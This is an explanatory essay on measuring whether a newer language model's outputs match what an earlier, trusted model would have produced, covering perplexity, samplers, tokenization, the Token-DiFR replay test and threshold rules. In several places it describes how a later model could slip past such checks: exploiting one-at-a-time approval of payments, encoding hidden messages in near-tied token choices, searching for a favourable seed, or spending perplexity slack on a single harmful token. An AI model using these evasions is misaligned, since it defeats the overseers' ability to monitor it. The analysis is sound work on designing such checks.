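# Measuring whether an output is one an earlier model would have produced

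## What would it mean for an earlier model to have produced an output?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. To write, it picks one of those words at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. AI companies release these models in succession, and the newest is usually both the most capable and the one people have had the least time to study. Some safety proposals therefore allow a newer model (the later model) to act only in ways that an older, better understood one (the earlier model) might have acted. To apply such a rule, someone must decide whether the earlier model would have produced a given text, program or action. "Would have produced" has at least five reasonable meanings, and they often give different answers for the same output.

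### Why the earlier model matters

The argument for such a rule is that if people have used a model for a long time and it has done little harm, they have some reason to trust an output it might well have given.

Several recent proposals treat time under observation as a safeguard. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists ways for the United States to slow the development of its most capable AI systems. One would let only AIs trained at least nine months earlier take part in AI research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) discusses this idea. In the version annawang prefers, a developer files a fingerprint of the new model's weights with an auditor and then uses the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, ten days at first and perhaps ninety later. The longer wait may be needed to find faults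 that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together. Rules like these apply to the whole model, whereas a rule about outputs would let developers use the later model immediately for anything the earlier model might also have done.

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) argue for trusting outputs that other models would also have produced. They are concerned with harm that no inspection can find, such as a secret message that a model hides in an innocent-looking picture. If one model, possibly malicious, writes a text that a second model would have written with nearly the same probability, releasing it is justifiable because a sound model would have produced it about as often. This rule discards outputs that only one model could have found, including the best ones. Kalai and colleagues accept this because a lone brilliant model could also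 be the malicious one. Their rule compares models available at the same time, whereas the rule discussed here compares an old model with a new one. They also warn that the outputs of even harmless models may overlap very little, in which case a strict rule would approve almost nothing.

*A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova et al., 2026) uses a related idea. It scores each token of a model's answer by how typical it is of a second, expert model. The expert is a reference for what is usual and does not verify facts. An earlier model has the same limitation, so if an output is typical of an earlier model, that is good evidence that the output is familiar but much weaker evidence that it is true.

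Inherited trust is also weaker in new situations. In circumstances it has never encountered, a model that learned by imitating people must assign some probability to actions those people would never take, because its training data is not enough to rule them out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) bases its criticism of current practice on this point. It proposes replacing the principle in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", and using as the standard an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. A good record therefore covers what the earlier model has done in familiar settings, and only part of what it could do.

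### From tokens to the probability of a text

Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the text "so long and thanks for" assigns probability 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If "all" is drawn at random, it is added to the text and the model computes new probabilities, including 0.77 for "the".

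The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these steps. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a prompt x and an output y made of the tokens y₁ to y_T,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Here p stands for the earlier model, and q will stand for the later one.

The same formula can score an existing text, whether it was written by a person, the same model or another model. The examiner feeds the text to the model and records the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the model would have written exactly this text in one attempt. Scoring can also measure probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling.

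Because no factor exceeds one, longer texts get smaller probabilities, and a page of normal prose has a probability too small for a computer to store in the usual way. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that practitioners therefore add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities.

### Four quantities in a language of three words

Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language whose only words are red, green and blue. Let the earlier model give red a probability of 0.8 and green and blue 0.1 each, whatever words came before. The text to score is "red red red red blue".

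Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability. It is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2. Red has a surprisal of 0.22 nats and blue has 2.30. The whole text has probability 0.8⁴ × 0.1, about 0.041, so its surprisal is 3.20 nats, or 0.64 per token.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For this text it is 1.89, equivalent to a choice among slightly fewer than two equally likely words at each step. A model that gave each colour a probability of one third would have a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text in this language. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models use the same token vocabulary.

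Entropy is the average surprisal of a model's own samples. For the earlier model it is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.64 nats per token. This matches the text's average surprisal because four of the text's five tokens are red, which is the proportion expected from the model's probabilities. Five reds in a row would be eight times as probable as the text above, but their average surprisal is only 0.22, well below the entropy. The most probable text can therefore be unlike most of what the model writes.

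KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two models. For each possible output, take the likelihood ratio, which is the probability under the later model divided by the probability under the earlier one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the later model's own outputs:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)].

Suppose the later model gives each colour a probability of one third. The ratio is then 0.42 for red and 3.33 for green and blue. The logarithms are −0.88 and 1.20, and their average, with two thirds of the weight on green and blue, is 0.51 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as the expected amount of evidence an observer gains that the later model is acting, if it is in fact acting. Ten tokens yield 5.1 nats on average, which shifts the odds by a factor of about 165. The divergence is zero only when the two models agree everywhere.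 It also depends on the order of the models, so exchanging them would give 0.46.

### Five readings of "would have produced"

On the weakest reading, an earlier model would have produced an output y if it could have, meaning that p(y) is above zero. Since p(y) is the product of the token probabilities, a single token with probability zero is enough to fail this test. But a neural language model gives almost every token some positive probability, so nearly every text passes, including harmful text, unless the sampling procedure removes unlikely tokens.

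A more practical test is whether the output is reachable, meaning that it would turn up within a feasible number of attempts. If the earlier model produces output y with probability p(y), the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent samples is 1 − (1 − p(y))^N, which becomes substantial when N is around 1/p(y). Almost no long text meets this standard word for word, so people who use the test group outputs that they treat as the same, such as all correct solutions to a problem, and count any of them as a match.

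Most of the evidence comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The model before this training (the base model) can stand for the earlier model, and the trained model for the later one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model solved.

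Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found much the same in twenty later models with only eight attempts per problem. Yang counted the problems that a later model solved but the base model missed in all eight attempts, then subtracted those for which the reverse was true. The difference added at most 2.1 percentage points to a later model's score on any of four test sets. Yang also examined individual reasoning steps. Of the new steps that a human confirmed in a random sample, nine in ten also appeared in the base model's samples.

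None of this shows that later models' outputs are reachable in general. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after the usual stage of supervised fine-tuning raised the share of school mathematics problems solved in one attempt but lowered the share solved within 32. Applied directly to the pretrained model, it raised both. Claims about reachability therefore also depend on the number of attempts allowed. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for stated sampling budgets, more questions lose a verified solution in such training than gain one.

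Someone may instead want to know whether the output looks ordinary, meaning that its average surprisal, or some other statistic, falls within the range of the earlier model's own samples. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* applied this test to two competition problems, with sixteen answers from each model. The trained model's answers had perplexities under the base model similar to those of the base model's more predictable samples. The paper concludes that the base model would be highly likely to generate them, but the measurement doesn't show this. Low perplexity means that tokens were easy to predict on average, and any particular long answer can still be very unlikely. Two problems is also a very small sample. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a counterexample, also from a small sample, in which fifteen correct answers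 to three problems that only a differently trained later model could solve had very high perplexity under the base model.

An output can be unsurprising under an earlier model and still be new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how likely the successful runs of two later models were under the base model they share. Runs from the model trained by reinforcement learning were more likely than runs from the model trained on examples. The study still classed 83.9% of the reinforcement-learning model's sequences as novel, compared with 97.7% for the other model.

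One can also ask whether the later model favours the output, meaning that q(y) is much larger than p(y). Unlike reachability and ordinariness, this test takes account of how the later model came to its output. Kalai and colleagues rely on this comparison. In their example, three pictures of a horse in a meadow look equally innocent, but one conceals a fictitious credit card number. Inspecting that picture doesn't reveal the number, but the model that made it gives it a far higher probability than the other models do. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better outputs of a trusted source, rely on a cap on the ratio q(y)/p(y).

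The questions so far all concern a single output, although the last also requires the later model's probability for it. A different question is whether the output comes from a policy that matches the earlier model's. A policy is a model's whole way of responding, so its outputs taken together have to resemble the earlier model's. KL divergence is one measure of this, and *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* is one proposal to cap it.

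Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* how little of a text has to change for the policy to change. They had a base model answer 120 competition problems and inserted its reinforcement-trained successor's most probable next token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the successor's own 19.3%, and the answers nearly doubled in length. All 1,920 answers began with the word "Alright". One answer with this opening is unremarkable, but the base model alone produced on average 15.6 different openings in 16 answers, so the change is noticeable only across many answers.

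The three-colour language is enough to compare these readings. The earlier model is the one defined above, and a million attempts counts as feasible.

| Output, and the later model it comes from | Possible | Reachable | Ordinary | Not favoured by the later model | From a matching policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 reds, 10 greens and 10 blues in one particular order; later model identical to the earlier | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
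| The same hundred words; later model writes exactly these half the time | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| A hundred reds; later model identical to the earlier | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| A single red; later model always writes red | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Twelve blues; later model copies the earlier except in one text in a million, when it writes twelve blues | yes | no | no | no | very nearly |

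The hundred mixed words have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ under the earlier model, so they fail the test of attempts even when the earlier model wrote them. If a later model writes the same sequence half the time, the likelihood ratio favors the later model by about 3 × 10²⁷ to 1, although, as with the hidden credit card number, the words alone don't reveal which model wrote them.

The single red is harder to deal with. Suppose "red" means "approve the payment", an answer the earlier model gives four times in five. A later model that always approves is at most 1.25 times as likely as the earlier one to give any given answer, so someone who checks its decisions one at a time will pass them all. But the probability that the earlier model would approve all of a hundred separate requests is only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A later model with a goal of its own could exploit one-at-a-time checking by approving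 exactly those payments that serve the goal.

The twelve blues pose the opposite problem. The earlier model would write them once in a trillion texts and the later model writes them once in a million, yet the KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.00001 nats per text. If those twelve words were an instruction that did serious damage, a test of the whole policy would barely register the millionfold increase in danger, while a test of the single output would detect it.

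## Which probabilities count as the earlier model's own?

Most of these readings need p(y), the earlier model's probability for the output, which the three-colour example supplied. A real model's files determine only a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token in a given context. The probability of a text also depends on the procedure that picks tokens from those scores, the words that came before, how the hardware rounds its sums, and how the text is divided into tokens. Anyone applying the rule has to settle all four, and some choices can give an ordinary text a probability of zero.

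### The sampler

The sampler is the procedure that turns logits into tokens. Its best-known setting is temperature, T, by which it divides every logit before converting the logits to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, while lowering it favours the likelier tokens. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

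Many samplers also truncate the distribution, setting the probability of less likely tokens to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 0.95. The three-colour model shows how these settings affect two texts.

| Sampler | Red | Green and blue, each | "Red red red red blue" | Twelve blues |
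|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 1 in a trillion |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 1 in 7 × 10²¹ |
| Temperature 2 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.024 | 1 in 160 million |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the temperature from 0.5 to 2 changes the probability of twelve blues by a factor of about forty trillion, even though the model stays the same. Truncation has an even larger effect, since a single word rare enough to be cut off gives the whole text a probability of zero.

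In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on real models. They generated answers with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, under several samplers, and scored them all under a reference sampler with temperature 1, top-p 0.95 and top-k 50. Answers from the reference sampler had an average surprisal of 0.50 nats per token. Raising the temperature to 1.1 increased the average to 0.62, and lowering top-p to 0.85 reduced it to 0.37. At temperature 1.1, the reference sampler also gave zero probability to 0.85% of the tokens. If such tokens occur independently, only about one 500-token answer in seventy contains none of them.

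A model therefore has a different output distribution for each sampler. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) generated texts from one small Llama model under 37 sampler settings to study how the settings affect detectors. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) presents one such detector and reports that its test statistic shifts when the text was generated at a different temperature than the test assumes, and that the theorem behind its error guarantee then no longer applies.

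People trust the earlier model because of their experience with its deployed sampler, so that sampler seems the natural choice for scoring. If it truncated, however, nearly every long text from another source has probability zero, and almost nothing passes the test. Scoring at temperature 1 without truncation avoids this, but it also assigns probability to rare tokens that the deployed sampler always removed, so nobody has seen what the model does after writing them.

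### The prompt

The probability p(y | x) depends on the whole prompt x, which includes the user's question, the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the markers that separate speakers, and any tool descriptions.

Karvonen and colleagues sent the same 2,000 questions to five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, all at temperature 0. Answers from two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, differed noticeably from the reference model's. Both services used an older conversation format with an older system message, which probably explains much of the difference.

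Tools raise a similar problem. If the earlier model's prompt doesn't mention a search tool, the model will assign a very low probability to a correctly formatted call to that tool, even if it would readily use the tool when the prompt described it. Adding the description makes the comparison fairer, but the conditions then differ from those under which the earlier model established its record.

The examiner has to fix the prompt in advance, because nearly any text becomes probable if the prompt contains it and asks the model to copy it. A later model that could write part of the earlier model's prompt could use this to get almost anything approved. Fixing the prompt is harder for agents, because their own actions fill the context with material the earlier model may never have encountered.

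### The hardware

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 1.00012 rounds to 1. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why this affects users even when each calculation is repeatable. Servers process several requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order of the additions. The same question can therefore get different answers depending on how many other requests are processed with it.

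Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a competition test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations, and answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In one example, two runs produced the same text up to a word where "know" was more probable than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%) and slightly less probable in the other (46.64% to 46.65%), and the texts differed from then on. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

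Scores for an existing text are much more stable than newly generated texts, because the words are already fixed. Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B in five correct set-ups with different processors and software, and the average surprisal was 0.50 or 0.51 nats in each. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 vary much less. But they measured absolute changes, and surprisal depends on relative ones, so a tiny shift in a tiny probability can still matter.

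Rounding causes problems wherever a test has a hard cutoff. A token that barely falls inside the truncated set in one run can fall outside it in the next. Even with the same sampler and type of processor, about 0.04% of Llama's own tokens had probability zero when Karvonen and colleagues scored them afterwards. If such tokens were spread evenly through the text, roughly one 500-token answer in six would contain at least one, and so would be scored as impossible for the model that wrote it.

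Part of the difference arises because scoring a finished text uses a different sequence of calculations from writing it. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared the two at points where the model had given its top tokens nearly equal probability. Resuming from the model's saved internal state reproduced the next token's log probability exactly at 61–94% of these points. Feeding the text back in as a fresh prompt reproduced it exactly at only 2.6–5.7%, and at a tenth of the points the difference was about 0.05 nats or more.

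Software can remove this noise by keeping the order of additions independent of the batch, and doing so made all of Matteson's runs identical. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), earlier software of this kind slowed matrix multiplication by about 20% and worked only within one family of processors. The paper's system, ReproFuse, gives identical results across families.

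### One text, many token sequences

The formula for p(y | x) multiplies token probabilities, but the rule concerns texts, and many token sequences can produce the same text. A tokenizer normally divides a text in one fixed way, called its canonical tokenization. For the word "Tokens", the tokenizer of Llama 2 gives "Tok" and "ens". A model writing one token at a time can also produce "Tok", "en" and "s", which spell the same word. The probability of the word is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that spell it.

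*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 token sequences that spell "Tokens" and more than 10²⁶⁷ that spell the paper's own abstract. It also proves that computing the exact sum of the probabilities of all a text's sequences is intractable in general, so examiners usually score only the canonical sequence.

Scoring only the canonical sequence usually causes only a small error. In estimates for ordinary English, that sequence held almost all of the probability. But the error can be extreme. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical sequence held 0.04% of the total and another sequence held 99.48%, so scoring only the canonical one understates the word's probability by a factor of 2,500, or 7.8 nats. Non-canonical sequences also became more common as samples grew longer, mostly in code and in languages other than English, which is a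 problem for a rule that would often have to judge code.

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, give a way to measure how much probability canonical scoring misses in total. Let Z be the share of a model's own samples that are canonical. The canonical scores of all texts add up to Z instead of 1, so if Z is 0.9, canonical scoring misses a tenth of the total probability. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 raises every log probability by −log Z, which is 0.11 nats per text in this example. This corrects the total but not the scores of individual words, so the probability of "Hypnopaturist" would still be thousands of times too low.

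Better estimates of the sum are practical to compute. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) observed that much of the remaining probability belongs to sequences that differ from the canonical one by a single split token. Their method scores all of these and then a random selection of others. It never overestimates the sum, because it counts no sequence twice. The usual sampling method gave a lower, and therefore less accurate, estimate in 52–83% of cases, depending on the model and task, and took up to 36 times as long.

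### When the two models use different tokenizers

An earlier and a later model may well tokenize text differently, but the earlier model can still score a finished text. The examiner converts the later model's tokens back to characters, applies the earlier model's tokenizer and computes the total surprisal. To get an average, the examiner should divide by the number of bytes, because the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. *TokEval* (2026) adds that the bytes should be counted in the original text, since some tokenizers alter unusual characters and so change the text's length.

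Correcting for the tokenizer is the wrong choice for this question, because models that write the same texts equally often should get the same result. One such correction gives each tokenizer's simple token-frequency model a score of zero. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that two models that make identical predictions with different tokenizers then get different scores.

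Comparing the models token by token is much harder. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives the example "111+11=12". If the later model writes one digit at a time, its next token should be "2", to complete "122". But Llama 3's tokenizer has a single token for "122", so Llama 3 never writes "12" followed by "2". It therefore gives that last digit a probability of practically zero, although it could easily have written the whole correct answer. Simply multiplying token probabilities can also produce the opposite error, a positive probability for a token sequence that could never occur.

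Phan and colleagues define the right quantity as the probability that the earlier model writes a text that begins with the given tokens when the other tokenizer divides it. They can compute this exactly and with little computation if the other tokenizer's vocabulary comes from an earlier stage in building the model's own vocabulary. In general, the exact calculation can grow exponentially. Their approximation follows only the likely continuations and takes about half a second per token, or more than eight minutes for a thousand-token answer. They tested it by converting a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to single bytes and back, and the recovered probabilities closely matched the originals.

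### Did it, or would it have?

Once the examiner has made all these choices, p(y | x) has a definite value. That value is how often the earlier model would produce y given x, so it doesn't determine what the model would have written on this occasion.

The later model wrote the text, and the question is whether the earlier model would have produced it too. Detectors try to tell whether a model did produce a text, but this question is about something that never happened. It can still have an exact answer. A computer's random numbers come from a formula that always gives the same series for the same starting number, called the seed. If the prompt, sampler, arithmetic and seed are all fixed, the earlier model has exactly one output, and anyone can find it by running the model.

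Most current software draws tokens by the Gumbel-max method. For each possible token, it draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logit, then picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, each token comes up in proportion to its probability. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the random numbers are 0.3 for red, 1.2 for green and −0.4 for blue. The earlier three-colour model has log probabilities of −0.22, −2.30 and −2.30, so red has the highest total, 0.08. The later model gives every colour −1.10, so with the same random numbers green has the highest total, 0.10. The earlier model would not have written green with these random numbers, although it writes green one time in ten overall.

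*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student essays. It records the random numbers behind one essay, then reuses them with a different target grade in the prompt, so that the new essay stays close to the old one. A test for earlier models would also reuse the random numbers, but it would change the model instead of the prompt.

The answer is exact only for a particular piece of software. Some programs use another method, which draws one random number between 0 and 1 and takes the first token at which the running total of probabilities exceeds it. With the same seed and probabilities, this method can produce a different text.

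### Token-DiFR

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues turned replay into a practical test, Token-DiFR, to check whether a company that sells access to an open model runs that model or a cheaper version. The test has five steps.

1. The company and the examiner agree on the model, the numerical precision, the sampler and the seed.
2. The company generates an answer and hands over its tokens.
3. The examiner feeds the prompt and the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the logits at every position, which is several times faster than writing the answer again.
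4. At each position the examiner recreates the random numbers from the seed, adds them to the logits and finds the token that should have won. If the company's token is the same, the score is zero. Otherwise the score is the gap between the two totals, up to a fixed maximum.
5. The examiner averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with those of correct set-ups, which differ slightly because of rounding.

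In correct set-ups, typically more than 98% of tokens matched. Karvonen and colleagues then tried 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed models still matched on 92–93% of tokens. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random batch of tokens from the wrong set-up scores worse than a random batch from a correct one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model to test, the AUC was 0.53 with one token, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.98 with 100 tokens and 0.9993 with 300. If at most 1% of correct batches may fail, near-perfect detection takes about 1,000 tokens.

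The test is less able to detect small changes to the sampler. When the correct set-ups included several types of hardware, it detected a rise in Qwen3-30B-A3B's temperature from 1 to 1.1 with an AUC of only 0.77, even with 10,000 tokens. With matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

Replay is also harder to evade than a test of average surprisal. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of compressed models until their average surprisal matched the original's. Detectors based on surprisal then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

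### Why a better model fails the replay test

The same strictness makes the test nearly useless for approving a later model's work. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the right model with the wrong seed, between 76% and 85% of tokens still matched, since many tokens in ordinary text are almost certain. Yet for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test detected the wrong seed with an AUC of 0.9999 after 100 tokens. The model itself had written these texts in the approved way, but they failed because the test accepts only one text per seed.

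A different model is even less likely to pass. With shared random numbers, the two three-colour models pick the same colour 53% of the time, so a ten-word text matches word for word about once in 540 attempts. Closely related real models agree more often, but their texts are much longer. At the 4% disagreement rate that Zhang, Lu and colleagues found, a 300-token answer has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of containing no differences, if the differences are independent. Those few differing tokens accounted for most of the improvement, so a test that rejects them also rules out most of the improvement.

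The earlier model would have written any text that passes word for word, so the developer could have gotten that text by running the earlier model.

The test must allow some mismatches on ordinary hardware, which gives the later model a little freedom. If it could choose between two nearly tied tokens at 2% of positions, a thousand-token answer would offer twenty such choices, or about a million possible versions, and the choice of version could encode a hidden message. Accepting a match under any seed gives the later model far more freedom. It can search for a seed under which the earlier model produces a particular text, so a pass shows only that the earlier model could produce that text under some seed.

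## Can a threshold on probability or perplexity decide it?

The simplest rule, approving any output that has at least a stated probability under the earlier model, fails even if the examiner fixes the sampler and prompt in advance, because a text's probability depends much more on its length than on its content. For example, if the earlier model writes a 1,000-token answer with an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per token, about what Karvonen and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, the total surprisal is 500 nats. The answer then has a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, even though the model wrote it.

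With a minimum probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the rule would reject the earlier model's own answers if they were longer than about 230 tokens. It would also accept a string of ten tokens that each had one chance in 100,000, which would probably be gibberish. Lowering the minimum to 10⁻²¹⁷ would allow the 1,000-token answer, but also any string of 43 such tokens.

Probability can favor short texts so strongly that the most probable output is empty. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that finds the most probable translation of a sentence under a neural translation model, and applied it to 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and almost always empty for those of more than 40 tokens. For a long sentence, the probability of any real translation falls below even the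 small probability of stopping immediately.

### Dividing by length

Perplexity removes the effect of length because it depends on the average surprisal per token. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = p(y)^(−1/T) = exp(−(1/T) log p(y)).

The 1,000-token answer has a perplexity of 1.65, as would a text of 50 or 50,000 tokens with the same average surprisal.

A limit on perplexity also sets a minimum probability, but that minimum shrinks as the text gets longer. A text y of T tokens has perplexity at most c exactly when its probability p(y) is at least c⁻ᵀ. With a limit of 2, a 1,000-token text passes if its probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. The probabilities of all 1,000-token texts add up to at most 1, so the limit by itself guarantees only that no more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, about 10³⁰¹, can pass.

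Stahlberg and Byrne tried the same correction on translations, dividing each translation's log probability by its length. On about half of their test set, the best-scoring translations then had roughly the right length but were still slightly worse than those from the usual approximate search. They call the correction a heuristic with no justification in probability theory.

The correction also works poorly for short texts. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to score 2,786 passages from well-written Wikipedia articles. Most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. For example, a sentence about the emperor Nero's rulings had a perplexity of 77, and a shorter one about his wish to be popular had a perplexity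 of 188. The two sentences together had a perplexity of 61, because the first made the second easier to predict. Removing the final punctuation mark from passages raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, with the largest effects on short passages.

The prompt for a tested output supplies some of the context that Wang and colleagues' passages lacked. But an average over a dozen tokens still depends heavily on each of them, so short outputs need a looser threshold than long ones.

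### Setting the limit on the earlier model's own samples

The examiner can choose the limit by having the earlier model answer many prompts of the relevant kind and computing the perplexity of each answer. Suppose there are 999 answers of similar length, and the limit is the tenth-highest perplexity among them. A new answer from the earlier model then has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, because it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. This holds for any distribution of perplexities, as long as the new prompt comes from the same source as the old ones. Choosing the limit this way controls how often the rule rejects the earlier model's own answers, but not how often it accepts answers that model would never write.

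A threshold calibrated on one kind of text can be wrong for another. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests, so none of those requests exceeded it. On ordinary instructions from another collection, the same threshold wrongly flagged 6% of prompts on average, and 11% with one of the five models tested.

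The right limit also varies with the task. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor of several models, which is the exponential of their entropy per token and roughly the perplexity expected of a model's own samples. It was between 1.23 and 1.35 on science and mathematics exam questions. On story writing, it ranged from about 2.2 to 4, depending on the model's training. The story tests used other models and a higher temperature, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a limit of 4 would suit some of the models writing stories but accept exam answers with about three times the perplexity of a model's own. A limit of 1.4 would suit the exams but reject nearly every story.

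Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually fell over the course of an answer and rose again when unexpected material entered the context. A limit calibrated on whole answers is therefore too strict for the opening of an answer.

Even a well-calibrated limit accepts answers that are much less probable than the earlier model's average answer. Suppose that in the earlier model's 1,000-token answers, the surprisal of individual tokens has a mean of 0.5 nats and a standard deviation of 1 nat, and that tokens vary independently. The average surprisal of an answer then has a standard deviation of 0.032 nats, and a limit that wrongly rejects 1% of the earlier model's answers is 0.574 nats, a perplexity of 1.77. An answer exactly at this limit has a total surprisal 74 nats above the mean, which makes it about 10³² times less probable than an answer with average surprisal.

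### What the average hides

A later model can use all of that slack in one place. If one token in the 1,000-token answer has a probability of 10⁻⁹, its surprisal is 20.7 nats instead of 0.5. The total rises from 500 to 520 nats, and the perplexity from about 1.65 to 1.68. This is well under the limit of 1.77, and an answer with three such tokens would also pass. Yet one such token can be a "not" that reverses a safety instruction or a wrong digit in the account number for a payment.

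*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's average surprisal can be arbitrarily low on a long text that it would not produce. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a model of a common type can copy some endless string correctly and with complete confidence, however much of it the prompt contains. Then there must be other strings that the model copies wrongly, even though its average surprisal at their correct copies tends to zero as the strings get longer.

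Veličković and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, by comparing a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability the model assigned to the final one fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The researchers attribute these results mainly to the way perplexity averages over tokens, though they see other faults in the measure too.

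Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind met the same difficulty in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, where they used log probabilities to estimate how close a model was to making a particular tool call. When they averaged over tokens, a run of probable tokens could mask an improbable one at the start, such as the marker that opens the call. Summing the log probabilities instead would have favoured short sequences. They also tried using only the least probable token, but this brought no practical improvement in their application.

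### Strange texts with low perplexity

Any text that is easy to predict passes an upper limit on perplexity, including texts the earlier model would hardly ever write. Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each of their Wikipedia passages twelve times, and the average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. A few extreme passages inflate the first average, but perplexity fell for every passage. After a phrase has appeared several times in a row, a model gives another repetition a high probability. It seldom starts such a loop in the middle of a good article, but the improbable start has little effect on perplexity, which is averaged over all the tokens.

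Memorised text has the same effect. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for general readers, a powerful model's perplexity on long sequences it has memorised from its training data may approach 1, the lowest possible value. Suppose someone asks the earlier model for a soup recipe and the answer under test is the text of a well-known software licence. The first ten tokens might have a total surprisal of 60 nats, since almost nobody answers a recipe request with a licence. If the model has memorised the rest, each of the other 990 tokens might add only 0.01 nats, giving a total of about 70 nats and a perplexity of 1.07. That is far lower than the perplexity of a genuine recipe, although the model would begin its answer this way only about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

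Any particular 1,000-token recipe has a probability of around 10⁻²¹⁷, much lower than the licence's. The model writes recipes because there are so many possible ones that together they account for nearly all of the probability. An upper limit doesn't account for this difference, but a test that also rejects averages far below the model's entropy would reject the licence.

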